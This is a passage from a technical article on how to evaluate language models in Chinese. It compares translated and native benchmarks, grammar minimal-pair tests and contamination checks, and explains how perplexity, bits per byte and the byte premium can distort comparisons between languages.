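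These results suggest that MGSM has leaked, but give little sign that MMMLU has. Neither method is precise. Labeling the same English problems with a different dataset's name changed one model's recognition rate by 23 points. The models were also fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Translated and native Chinese as training data

An older experiment shows that machine-translated Chinese is not equivalent to Chinese written by people. In *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared training on the Chinese part of XNLI, which has 390,000 machine-translated examples, with training on OCNLI, which has 50,000 examples that people wrote in Chinese.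 (Professional translators produced only XNLI's test data.) The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RoBERTa, a model pretrained on Chinese, and XLM-R, a multilingual model, on new OCNLI examples and on a set of hand-written examples of particular features of Chinese.

| Training data | RoBERTa, OCNLI | RoBERTa, hand-written | XLM-R, OCNLI | XLM-R, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
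| Translated (390,000) | 70.3 | 67.7 | 72.6 | 60.9 |
| Native (50,000) | 79.1 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| English only (390,000) | – | – | 72.0 | 70.2 |

Models trained on the small native set scored 7 to 9 points higher on OCNLI than models trained on the much larger translated one, but the test favors them because its examples come from the same collection as their training data. On the hand-written examples, training on the native set gave RoBERTa no advantage and XLM-R a 7-point advantage. Compared with training XLM-R directly on the English data, training it on a Chinese translation of that data raised its score by less than a point on OCNLI and lowered it by 9 points on the hand-written examples.

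The researchers replaced one word in a Chinese sentence with a synonym or an antonym, for instance "big" with "small" in "the disagreement about local revenue is relatively big". RoBERTa trained on translated data labeled 99.8 percent of the synonym pairs as equivalent, but only 52.3 percent of the antonym pairs as contradictions. Apparently it often labeled two sentences as equivalent because they shared most of their words. After training on OCNLI, it scored 73.7 percent on the synonym pairs and 71.8 percent on the antonym pairs.

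The experiment studied training data and machine translation from before 2021, so its numbers do not apply to present-day tests. But its results make it risky to assume that a score on translated Chinese predicts a score on native Chinese.

### The Translation Tax

Lin and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's score on a translated test comes from cues. They compare the score on the Chinese translation with the score the model would get if the same questions were in natural Chinese:

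translated score − natural score = *TT* + *E*.

The Translation Tax, *TT*, is the gain from traces of English, and *E* is the effect of distorted meaning, which is normally negative. If traces of English add 3 points and distorted meaning subtracts 3, the two scores are equal even though the translation has affected many answers. American content does not appear in the formula because a natural Chinese version of the same question would keep it.

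Nobody has versions of the questions written naturally in Chinese, so the researchers tried to estimate in four indirect ways how much translation lowers scores. They tested up to nine models on 228 MMMLU questions and 100 Belebele questions, asking for a single-letter answer and giving no examples.

The first estimate used back-translation. A DeepSeek model translated the Chinese questions back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both the original English and the back-translated version. If the round trip removed helpful cues, the models should score lower on the back-translated version. They lost an average of 2.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. The result depends on gpt-5.4-mini, which gave no readable answer to 13 to 18 percent of the MMMLU questions. Without that model, the loss was 1.5 points and the interval included zero.

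Even a clear drop in scores would not show that the models had been using cues, because back-translation can introduce errors or awkward English, either of which could lower scores. The models in this experiment also never read any Chinese. Lin and colleagues therefore call the estimate a noisy upper bound on the tax.

For the second estimate, bilingual readers were supposed to rate how strongly each Chinese question showed its English origin. If cues helped, questions with higher ratings should show larger effects. A language model did the rating instead, and it covered only 30 questions, 26 of them completely. For GPT-4o, 25 of the 26 showed no difference between the original and back-translated English, which left almost no differences to compare with the ratings.

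### A ranking that flips

The third estimate comes from comparing the translated MMMLU questions with 545 Chinese questions from INCLUDE, taken from examinations written in Chinese. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Translated | Native | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 78.4 | 78.2 | +0.2 | −6.4 to +6.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 67.4 | 64.5 | +2.9 | −4.3 to +10.1 |
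| gpt-5.4-mini | 80.3 | 79.1 | +1.2 | −5.7 to +7.6 |
| deepseek-chat | 76.7 | 84.5 | −7.8 | −14.3 to −1.5 |
| qwen-max | 72.7 | 85.1 | −12.5 | −19.0 to −5.9 |
| glm-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 | +4.0 | −3.7 to +11.5 |

GPT-4o scores 5.7 points higher than qwen-max on the translated questions but 6.9 points lower on the native ones, so the choice of test determines which model looks better.

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The gap between the two models shifts by 12.6 points from one test to the other, with a margin of error of about 7. By the rule of thumb for two models on the same questions, qwen-max's lead on 545 questions is clearly significant. GPT-4o's lead on the 228 translated questions falls just short of significance, so it is uncertain that GPT-4o is better on that set.

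It is much harder to say that translation caused the reversal. The MMMLU questions cover academic subjects, while the INCLUDE questions come from regional Chinese examinations. Nobody matched the two sets for topic, difficulty or style. Qwen-max may do better on INCLUDE because it learned more of the content of Chinese examinations, and some INCLUDE questions may have been in its training data. Translation may even have had no effect, and MMMLU may test knowledge that GPT-4o has and qwen-max lacks.

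The result therefore does not show that English cues help GPT-4o, or that qwen-max is better at Chinese. The third Chinese model, glm-4.5, even did slightly better on the translated questions. To isolate the effect of translation, a tester would need the same questions in both translated and natural Chinese.

Absolute scores on the native test also vary between studies. The original INCLUDE study reported 66.1 percent for GPT-4o on Chinese questions, 12 points lower than the score here, perhaps because the selection of questions, the prompt or the model version differed.

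### Rewriting the Chinese

The fourth estimate came closest to that ideal. A DeepSeek model was told to rewrite 119 of the translated MMMLU questions in more natural Chinese while keeping the meaning, options and answer. Six models then answered both versions. The main analysis leaves out glm-4.5, which gave a readable answer to only 34 percent of the rewritten questions.

The five remaining models scored 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions (interval −1.7 to +7.1). Lin and colleagues had sorted the questions beforehand by how much "residue" of English they supposedly contained. Rewriting raised the score by 10.3 points on high-residue questions and lowered it by 1.5 points on low-residue ones.

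A positive number here means that models scored higher on natural Chinese than on the translated wording, so the sum of *TT* and *E* in the formula above is negative. If the rewriting worked as intended, translation hurt scores more than any cues helped them, the reverse of the inflation that the researchers meant to measure. They describe the back-translation and rewriting results as two small positive contrasts, but the two positive numbers have opposite meanings.

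The difference between the high-residue and low-residue questions may also have nothing to do with English. The researchers sorted the questions by how the three OpenAI models answered them, not by reading them. A question was high-residue if all three models answered the English version correctly and at least one got the Chinese version wrong, and low-residue if all three got both versions right.

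Suppose that each of the three models answers a certain Chinese question correctly 80 percent of the time. The question enters the high-residue group only if at least one model fails, so their average score on it is at most 67 percent. If the tester asked the same question again without rewriting it, the average would tend to return to 80 percent, a gain of at least 13 points. On low-residue questions the three models start at 100 percent, so their scores can only fall. This effect, known as regression to the mean, would produce the pattern that Lin and colleagues found. It should affect the two Chinese models less, because their answers were not used to sort the questions, but the researchers do not report the two groups separately for these models. Asking the unchanged Chinese questions a second time would show how much of the gain comes from the rewriting.

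An earlier version of the analysis showed an apparent difference in how rewriting affected the OpenAI and Chinese models, largely because of a formatting error. The rewritten options already began with a letter, and the program added another, so models saw "A. A." before the first option. After the correction, and without glm-4.5, the difference between the two groups was −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +5.8.

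One author checked 50 rewritten questions without seeing the models' scores and rejected one, which had lost a list of statements needed to answer it. An independent second checker rejected four. On the 46 questions that both accepted, the average gain fell to 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +6.8. No person rewrote the questions, so the effect of natural Chinese on these models' scores has not been measured.

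## Tests written in Chinese

Tests written in Chinese contain no translation errors or leftover English wording, but they have no English version to compare answers with. The two main kinds are examinations and grammar tests. Examinations test knowledge, though a model also needs enough Chinese to understand the questions. Grammar tests require no knowledge of the world and check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct Chinese sentence than to a faulty one.

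### Examination questions

| Test | Questions in Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 in 52 subjects | mostly mock exams and small local exams |
| CMMLU | about 11,500 in 67 subjects | Chinese exams of various kinds |
| INCLUDE | 545 in the smaller release, 12,425 in INCLUDE-2.0 | regional and professional exams |
| MultiLoKo | 500 | questions written for the test about local topics |

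C-Eval has four levels, which *WisdomBot* (2025) lists as middle school, high school, college and vocational. Its makers published the answers to the 1,346 validation questions but kept the answers to the 12,342 test questions private. The remaining 260 questions provide five per subject, the number of solved examples that testers often put in a prompt. To get a score on the test questions, developers submit their model's answers to the official leaderboard, as *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* describes for the Chinese version of Mixtral.

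Some questions written in China don't require knowledge of China. For example, anyone who has studied economics can answer C-Eval's question about the Lorenz curve. C-Eval's sections on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, and CMMLU's section on Chinese driving rules, depend much more on local knowledge. A total score combines both kinds of question, so a model can do well on C-Eval largely because it is good at science.

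MultiLoKo (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) focuses on local knowledge. It has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written separately for each language. People also translated the questions into and out of English, so a tester can compare a model's results on local and translated questions.

### What a wrong answer means

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a manual classification of the errors that one of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models made on INCLUDE. In Chinese, over 96 percent came from missing or wrong facts, not from misunderstanding the question or the options. For a model this strong, a native exam therefore mainly tests knowledge.

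An error that looks like a missing fact can still be partly due to language. The same researchers found that models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. A model might have learned a fact from Chinese text but fail to recall it while reasoning in English. This would fit Romanou and colleagues' finding that frontier models do better on regional questions in the original language. Sorting errors into missing facts and misunderstandings cannot reveal such cases.

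Skorobogat and colleagues also compared INCLUDE scores with two other rankings of the same models. INCLUDE's ranking was similar to that of MMLU-Pro in English, with a correlation of 0.83. It did not match the ranking on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, with a correlation of −0.26.

These correlations come from only three models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, which gives six data points. With six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.83 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the negative figure does not show that models with higher INCLUDE scores give worse answers to users. The result for MMLU-Pro is firmer, but it covers INCLUDE as a whole rather than its Chinese part alone.

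### Saturation and the Benchmark Health Index

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. In 2023, GPT-4 led C-Eval with 66.4 percent. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less useful this and other tests have since become. They collected the scores that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and kept the 158 tests with results for at least three models. They gave each test three scores between 0 and 1.

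- **Discrimination** combines two measures of how far apart the models are. One is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 percent of the observed range. The other is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.
- **Anti-saturation** measures the room left for improvement. Four fifths of it is 1 minus the models' average score, with stronger models counting for more. The rest is a similar calculation projected 30 days ahead from the recent trend.
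- **Impact** measures how many capable models have a reported result. It is the square root of those models' share of the total capability of all 117.

To estimate a model's capability, the researchers counted how often it beat other models on all the remaining tests. The test under review therefore has no influence on the weights. The index is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much each score varies and how little it overlaps with the others:

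index = 0.3263 × discrimination + 0.3574 × anti-saturation + 0.3163 × impact.

For C-Eval, this gives 0.3263 × 0.2674 + 0.3574 × 0.0935 + 0.3163 × 0.2816, or about 0.21. The published figure is 0.2098.

| Test | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index | Rank of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.771 | 0.685 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.572 | 0.392 | 57 |
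| MMLU | 0.322 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.250 | 126 |
| GSM8K | 0.392 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 140 |
| C-Eval | 0.267 | 0.094 | 0.282 | 0.210 | 143 |

The index has no absolute meaning, but its parts are easier to interpret. C-Eval's anti-saturation score of 0.094 implies that the models with reported results averaged about 90 percent on the test. It also had the lowest discrimination score of the seven tests the researchers picked out beforehand as saturated. A difference of a point or two between leading models on C-Eval is therefore weak evidence that one is better at Chinese.

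The index probably exaggerates the problem. Nearly a third of it depends on how many strong models have a published score, and American developers have little reason to publish scores on a Chinese exam. If mostly similar models report C-Eval scores, those scores will also be close together, which lowers discrimination. Neither point affects the high average. C-Eval can still separate weaker models, since the Chinese version of Mixtral scored only about 50 percent on the private questions.

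The index also cannot show whether models score high because they have become better at Chinese exams or because they saw the questions in training.

### Looking for leaked questions

C-Eval publishes the answers to its validation questions but not to its test questions, which allows a rough check for memorization. A model that has memorized the validation questions should score noticeably higher on them than on the test questions. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* reports both scores for six models, with and without solved examples in the prompt. The validation score was higher in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.1 points and 2.7 on average.

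This gap is not clear evidence of leakage. With 1,346 questions and scores near 50 percent, the margin of error on the validation set is also about 2.7 points. All six models answered the same questions, so if those questions happened to be slightly easier, every model would do better on them. Mistral's original Mixtral, which had no additional training in Chinese, has the gap too. A much larger gap for one model than for the others would be more suspicious.

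The check also misses models trained on the original exam papers and their answers, because both scores would then rise together. New questions, such as those from exams held after a model's training cutoff, are safer.

### Which tests still separate the leading models

INCLUDE's Chinese questions leave more room for higher scores than C-Eval's. Lin and colleagues recorded a best score of 85.1 percent on them, though they tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. INCLUDE-2.0 has over 20 times as many Chinese questions as INCLUDE, so it can detect much smaller differences in scores.

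Zhu and colleagues picked five tests as still useful for frontier models: Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Lancer, BrowseComp, ARC-AGI-2 and LiveCodeBench. They cover expert knowledge, programming, web research and abstract puzzles, and none of them tests Chinese. Even these do not stay useful for long. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Making an exam harder usually means adding harder reasoning or rarer facts, so a harder Chinese exam would not necessarily reveal more about a model's Chinese.

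### How a minimal pair is scored

Grammar tests avoid the problem of knowledge by using minimal pairs. A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CLiMP*, give this example:

- 王鑫把自行车扔了, "Wang Xin threw away the bike"
- 王鑫被自行车扔了, "Wang Xin was thrown away by the bike"

The word 把 (*bǎ*) moves the object in front of the verb, and 被 (*bèi*) makes the sentence passive. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each sentence in a pair, and the model gets a point if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model receives no question or instruction and writes no answer, so problems with answer format cannot affect the result.

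Comparing total probabilities works only if the two sentences are equally long, which CLiMP's makers ensured. Other pairs differ in length. One from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, contrasts 他是司机, "he is a driver", with 他司机, "he driver". With invented log probabilities:

| Sentence | 他 | 是 | 司机 | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 他是司机 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −10.5 | −3.5 |
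| 他司机 | −3.0 | – | −7.0 | −10.0 | −5.0 |

As with answer options of different lengths, the total favors the shorter sentence, so Liu and colleagues compare averages. Other tests choose the sentence with the lower perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of the average. The perplexities for this pair are about 33 and 148, which gives the same result. Averaging also has a weakness, because adding a very predictable word can raise a sentence's average.

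### CLiMP's translated vocabulary

CLiMP has 16 sets of 1,000 pairs. A program generated the pairs by filling templates, which specify what kind of word goes in each position, with words from a list. Xiang and colleagues wrote templates for Chinese grammar but translated most of the word list from BLiMP, the English test they based CLiMP on.

*SLING* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) criticized CLiMP's word list. English word lists contain "buy", "buys" and "bought" as separate entries, but Chinese verbs do not change form, so all three become 买. After removing such repetitions, *SLING* counted 1,272 different words, including 230 names, instead of the 3,456 that CLiMP had reported. The list also did not record which nouns can sensibly do what to which others.

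They then examined the first 50 pairs that contrast 把 with 被. In six, CLiMP had marked the wrong sentence as correct. For example, it marked "the report relocated the university" as correct and "the report was relocated by the university" as wrong. In at least nine more, both sentences were acceptable, as in 吴宇涛把图书馆调查了, "Wu Yutao investigated the library", and its passive counterpart. Four more pairs were nonsense, such as one about someone lifting a mouth. At least 19 of the 50 pairs therefore did not test what they were meant to test.

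Some of the templates were also flawed. One set tests whether a model chooses 他自己 ("himself") or 她自己 ("herself") to match the subject's gender, but the subjects are names, and Chinese names do not always reveal gender. A wrong choice may therefore come from misjudging the name's gender rather than from a grammatical error.

In CLiMP's own validation, native speakers agreed with the labels on its pairs 95.8 percent of the time. For the 把 pairs, agreement was only 85.0 percent, the lowest of the nine areas of grammar. A model's overall CLiMP score therefore doesn't show the large differences in quality among the pairs, and its score on the 把 pairs is especially hard to interpret.

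### Pairs with two grammatical sentences

Song and colleagues built a test called SLING from a collection of real Chinese sentences that linguists had analyzed. It has 38 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Native speakers chose the intended sentence 97.1 percent of the time. The 18 models tested averaged 69.7 percent, and the best, a small Chinese model called BERT, reached 84.8 percent. The results are from 2022, and the models are now old.

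In eight of the 38 sets, both sentences are deliberately grammatical, such as "The male shop assistant got rid of him" and "The male shop assistant got rid of her". An unbiased model should prefer each sentence about half the time. The corresponding grammar pair adds 自己 ("self") to the end of each sentence, so only "himself" is correct. If a model already preferred "him" before the addition, its choice of "himself" is weak evidence that it knows the grammar.

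The models showed strong biases on the additional sets. With a female subject, every model preferred the female pronoun even when either was possible. With a male subject, only four models were roughly neutral. The models also had preferences about number, and PanGu-α, a Chinese model, chose the singular so consistently that it scored 0.0 percent on the pairs about singular and plural pronouns.

The published averages for pronouns nevertheless include these eight sets, in which both sentences of a pair are correct but only one counts as the right answer. A model with the expected bias can score close to 100 percent on them, while an unbiased model scores about 50 percent, so the SLING total partly rewards bias. Comparisons of models should leave these sets out of the total and use them only to interpret the other pronoun results.

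Other SLING pairs are hard for a better reason. In one, a male scholar at a female film director's shop applies for "his own" tax refund. The pronoun has to match the scholar, the subject, although the director is closer to it in the sentence. Models did worse when such a distracting noun was present, which suggests they relied partly on which noun was nearest.

### Models trained from scratch on Chinese

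ZhoBLiMP is the largest of the three grammar tests by number of constructions, with 118 sets of 300 pairs each. Eight linguists took constructions from a textbook of Chinese syntax, from journal articles and from the English BLiMP, then wrote the templates and the word list. The test includes the 把 and 被 constructions, which SLING leaves out. Native speakers agreed with its labels 94.6 percent of the time.

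The estimate that a model needs about a billion tokens to learn most Chinese grammar comes from this test. Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on samples of 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens from over 7,000 Chinese books. Because they controlled the training text, they could measure the effect of the amount of Chinese directly:

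- From 10 to 100 million tokens, accuracy rose by 14 points on average.
- From 100 million to 1 billion, most models gained more than 5 points, and the largest gained 10.
- From 1 to 3 billion, accuracy began to level off.

Repeating the text also helped. A model with 160 million parameters scored 73 percent after one pass over 100 million tokens and 77.2 percent after three passes. One pass over a billion tokens gave 78 percent. The number of tokens in a training set therefore doesn't fully describe how much Chinese a model was trained on unless the developer also states the number of passes.

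The largest of these models, trained only on books, scored 83.0 percent. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 82.9, although its 18 trillion training tokens probably included far more Chinese. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which has no particular focus on Chinese, scored 78.5. The test distinguishes models that have barely learned Chinese from those that have learned its basic grammar, but it is much less useful for ranking models that have passed that point. A high score also does not mean that a model can write a good letter in Chinese.

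People still did better than every model, by more than 20 points in three areas: pronouns such as "himself", sentences with omitted parts, and quantifiers. One quantifier pair contrasts 没有人吃了超过九块糖果, "no one ate more than nine candies", with the same sentence using "at least nine". Both sentences seem possible on their own, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such pairs depend on the wider conversation as well as on syntax. Larger models did better here, with Qwen2.5 rising from 31.5 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 71.2 percent at 32 billion.

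For several constructions, accuracy fell during training before it rose again. In one set of sentence pairs, the model has to prefer a question about "that man" to a faulty question about "any man". Early in training, the model learned to prefer the phrase "any man", and it learned only later that the phrase does not fit the rest of the question. A model trained on a small amount of Chinese may therefore do worse on some pairs than one trained on even less.

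Models can sometimes succeed on minimal pairs without understanding grammar. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) trained very simple models, which predict a word from the four units before it, on speech addressed to children. These matched or beat a neural model trained on the same text on about a third of the English BLiMP sets. Sentences generated from templates have much the same structure, so a simple rule can often get them right. On CLiMP, such models scored up to 78.8 percent on which complement can follow a verb, but no better than chance on matching pronouns to more distant nouns, so results on individual constructions are more informative than the total.

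### Can a translated test stand in for a native one?

Native tests take work to build, and many languages have few of them. A translated test would be an acceptable substitute if it led to the same conclusions about which models are better.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared how 30 models ranked on several tests with how users of Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) ranked them. In Chinese, the rank correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, 0.47 for a machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for the professionally translated Global MMLU. Because professional translation hardly raised the correlation, translation errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between CMMLU and the translated tests.

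The evidence for native tests is weaker than it appears from these numbers. With only 30 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from about 0.1 to 0.7 for the machine-translated MMLU. CMMLU was also the only native Chinese test in the comparison, and two translated tests, MGSM (0.86) and the science test ARC (0.82), correlated more strongly with users' judgments. A test's subject may matter more than whether its questions were originally written in Chinese.

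A high correlation can also arise because strong models do well on everything. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from what a translated test adds. They studied Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, not Chinese. They paired seven native tests with a DeepL translation of MMLU into the same language, and used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the two rankings of 29 models agreed.

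They then predicted each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in that language, and checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. They called the improvement robust only if it was statistically significant and persisted when any one model family was left out.

| Native test | Agreement of rankings | Additional variation explained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
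| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 7.6% | robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.9% | marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 5.9% | marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | not significant |

The translated MMLU ranked the models much as the Danish citizenship tests did, but this agreement is not enough on its own, because the translated test added almost nothing to what the models' size and reading scores already predicted. It also added little for the Estonian school exams, but there the reason was that size and reading scores alone explained 95 percent of the variation.

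Translated MMLU was most useful where the native test covered similar school and university subjects, and least useful for facts about Sweden. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones that required a written answer instead of multiple choice, so the format may explain part of the weak result.

If the same pattern holds in Chinese, a translated test could largely replace C-Eval's science sections but not MultiLoKo or questions about Chinese driving rules. Model rankings on translated and native tests may agree less in Chinese than in the Nordic and Baltic languages, because some developers train heavily on Chinese text and others do not. The order of GPT-4o and qwen-max reversed between translated and native questions, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two sets of questions also differed in subject.

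## Measuring prediction of Chinese and English text on one scale

Question tests work poorly on many base models, whether the questions are translated or written in Chinese. *Goldfish* (2024), by Chang, Arnett and colleagues, found that small base models score close to chance on reading and reasoning tests. Researchers therefore often compare base models on predicting text, which is the task that pretraining teaches. They take text that the model has not seen and add up how improbable each token was according to the model. This requires no questions or grading, and *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), a study of models in 250 languages, found that the total tends to predict how well a model does on other language tasks.

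Researchers can convert a sentence's probability into a score using several units. For the same model and the same pair of sentences, the choice of unit can make Chinese look much harder to predict than English, slightly harder, equally hard or easier.

### The formulas

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 costs three. In general, a token with probability P costs −log₂ P bits. Adding up the tokens of a sentence gives its total bits:

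total bits = −Σ log₂ P(token | all tokens before it)

The other common measures divide this total by some length:

perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens)

bits per character = total bits / number of characters

bits per byte = total bits / number of bytes

Lower is better on all four measures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) explains perplexity using a die. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone about to roll a fair 16-sided die. Some papers use natural logarithms and give the total in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), but perplexity is the same either way.

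### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a Chinese sentence has 40 characters. Each character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, so the sentence takes 120 bytes. Its English translation has 130 letters, spaces and punctuation marks, which take one byte each. A model needs 160 bits to encode each sentence, and its tokenizer splits the Chinese into 40 tokens and the English into 32.

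| Measure | Chinese | English | Which looks harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2^(160/40) = 16 | 2^(160/32) = 32 | English |
| Bits per character | 160/40 = 4.00 | 160/130 = 1.23 | Chinese, by a factor of 3.25 |
| Bits per byte | 160/120 = 1.33 | 160/130 = 1.23 | Chinese, by 8 percent |
| Total bits | 160 | 160 | neither |

Every row uses the same model and the same probabilities. Bits per character differ most because a Chinese character is often a whole word or half of one, while an English letter is a small fraction of a word. Perplexity reverses the order only because this tokenizer happens to split the Chinese sentence into shorter pieces.

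### Two models on the same Chinese text

Perplexity can also mislead when the language stays the same. Suppose a second model has a tokenizer with many long Chinese tokens and cuts the same 40 characters into 20 pieces:

| The Chinese sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 20 |
| Total bits | 160 | 150 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 181 |
| Bits per byte | 1.33 | 1.25 |

Model B predicts the sentence better, giving it a probability about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as high as model A does. Its perplexity is still 11 times that of model A, because each of its tokens covers more text and is harder to guess. Perplexity is therefore fair only for comparing models with the same tokenizer.

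Bits per byte does not have this problem. Both models are scored on the same 120 bytes, so the one with the lower total always has the lower bits per byte, whatever its tokenizer. Bits per character works equally well here, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer used it for this reason when they compared BERT and RoBERTa with multilingual models. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) doubt most comparisons between languages but accept that comparing models on one test set may be fair if the scores share a unit such as the character.

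Models must be compared on identical text, so results on a simplified version cannot be compared with results on a separately translated traditional one. The bytes must also be counted in the original text. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, designed a tokenizer that represents most Chinese characters with two bytes instead of three. They trained one model with it and one with a standard tokenizer, and divided each model's total bits by the text's ordinary UTF-8 length. On Chinese web text, the model with the standard tokenizer needed 1.012 bits per byte and the model with the new one needed 1.024. If they had divided by the length of the new tokenizer's shorter encoding, its model would have looked much worse.

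Kim and Jung's figures also show how perplexity behaves between languages. Their new tokenizer's model had almost the same bits per byte on Chinese and English web text, 1.02 and 1.03, but its perplexity was 9.87 in Chinese and 14.10 in English. The two measures are connected by

perplexity = 2^(bits per byte × bytes per token),

so the average token must have been about 3.2 bytes long in Chinese, roughly one character, and 3.7 bytes in English. If the Chinese tokens had been as long as the English ones, the Chinese perplexity would have been about 13.9, and almost all of the gap would have disappeared.

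The distortion is greatest for languages that a tokenizer was not built for. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a comparison of such measures across languages, tested GPT-2, which was trained on English, in four languages. GPT-2 had its best perplexity in Russian, but when given pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time in English and 43 percent in Russian, worse than guessing. The tokenizer cuts unfamiliar scripts into tiny pieces, and many are easy to guess from the piece before, which lowers the perplexity.

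### The byte premium

Bits per byte removes the tokenizer from a comparison, but between Chinese and English it leaves in the encoding. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call the size of this effect the byte premium, which is the ratio of the bytes that two languages need for the same content:

byte premium of Chinese = bytes of the Chinese text / bytes of the parallel English text.

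Chinese characters take three bytes each and English letters take one, but Chinese needs far fewer characters, which offsets at least part of the difference. Arnett and colleagues' printed table has no entry for Chinese, but Kim and Jung's byte counts for FLORES-200 supply the missing figures. The test portion of FLORES-200 has 1,012 sentences, each translated into more than 200 language varieties.

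| FLORES-200 | Characters that take three bytes | Bytes per sentence | Byte premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.04% | 130.5 | 1 |
| Chinese, simplified | 89.5% | 119.4 | 0.91 |
| Chinese, traditional | 92.7% | 114.8 | 0.88 |
| Japanese | 96.7% | 165.1 | 1.27 |
| Russian | 0.08% | 257.3 | 1.97 |
| Burmese | 92.6% | 460.0 | 3.52 |

These counts imply that the average sentence has about 43 characters in simplified Chinese, averaging 2.79 bytes each, and about 130 characters in English. The byte average is below three because digits and Latin letters take one byte. The Chinese sentence has 0.327 times as many characters as the English one, and multiplying that ratio by 2.79 gives the premium of 0.91.

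Chinese text takes slightly fewer bytes than the same text in English. A model that needs the same total bits for the Chinese and English versions of FLORES will therefore show 9 percent more bits per byte in simplified Chinese than in English, and 14 percent more in traditional. This means a model that is slightly better at predicting Chinese can look worse at it. In the worked example, a model that needed 155 bits for the Chinese sentence and 160 for the English would still look worse in Chinese, at 1.29 bits per byte against 1.23.

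The distortion is larger when the comparison includes other languages. A Russian sentence in FLORES takes more than twice as many bytes as its simplified Chinese counterpart, so a model could need twice the bits for Russian and still use fewer bits per byte. *Apples to Apples?* tested 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages using translations of the same texts. Chinese consistently ranked last in both bits per byte and bits per character. The same happened with the multilingual model BLOOM on Arabic, English, Russian and Chinese, although Chinese had the second-largest share of its training data among the four.

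Scores per byte can differ between languages for reasons other than training data. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences of bytes, with no human language, then gave it as much as a million bytes of Wikipedia in one of six languages, including Chinese and English. Its score fell from 8 bits per byte, the score for pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. They attribute the differences to the encoding and to how predictable each language and its articles are. Even pure guessing, at 8 bits per byte in both languages, gives different totals for the same content: 960 bits for the Chinese sentence in the worked example and 1,040 for the English.

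The byte premium can also be used to compare amounts of training data across languages. Arnett and colleagues calculate that 1 gigabyte of Georgian, with a premium of 4.34, holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Based on the FLORES premium, 1 gigabyte of simplified Chinese corresponds to about 1.09 gigabytes of English, so the amount of Chinese training data in bytes needs little correction. However, the premium varies with the texts used to measure it. For Burmese, it is 3.52 on FLORES and 5.10 on another collection, NLLB. Correcting the training shares of ten multilingual models for the byte premium improved predictions of their benchmark scores, but not significantly (p = 0.13).

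### Total bits on parallel text

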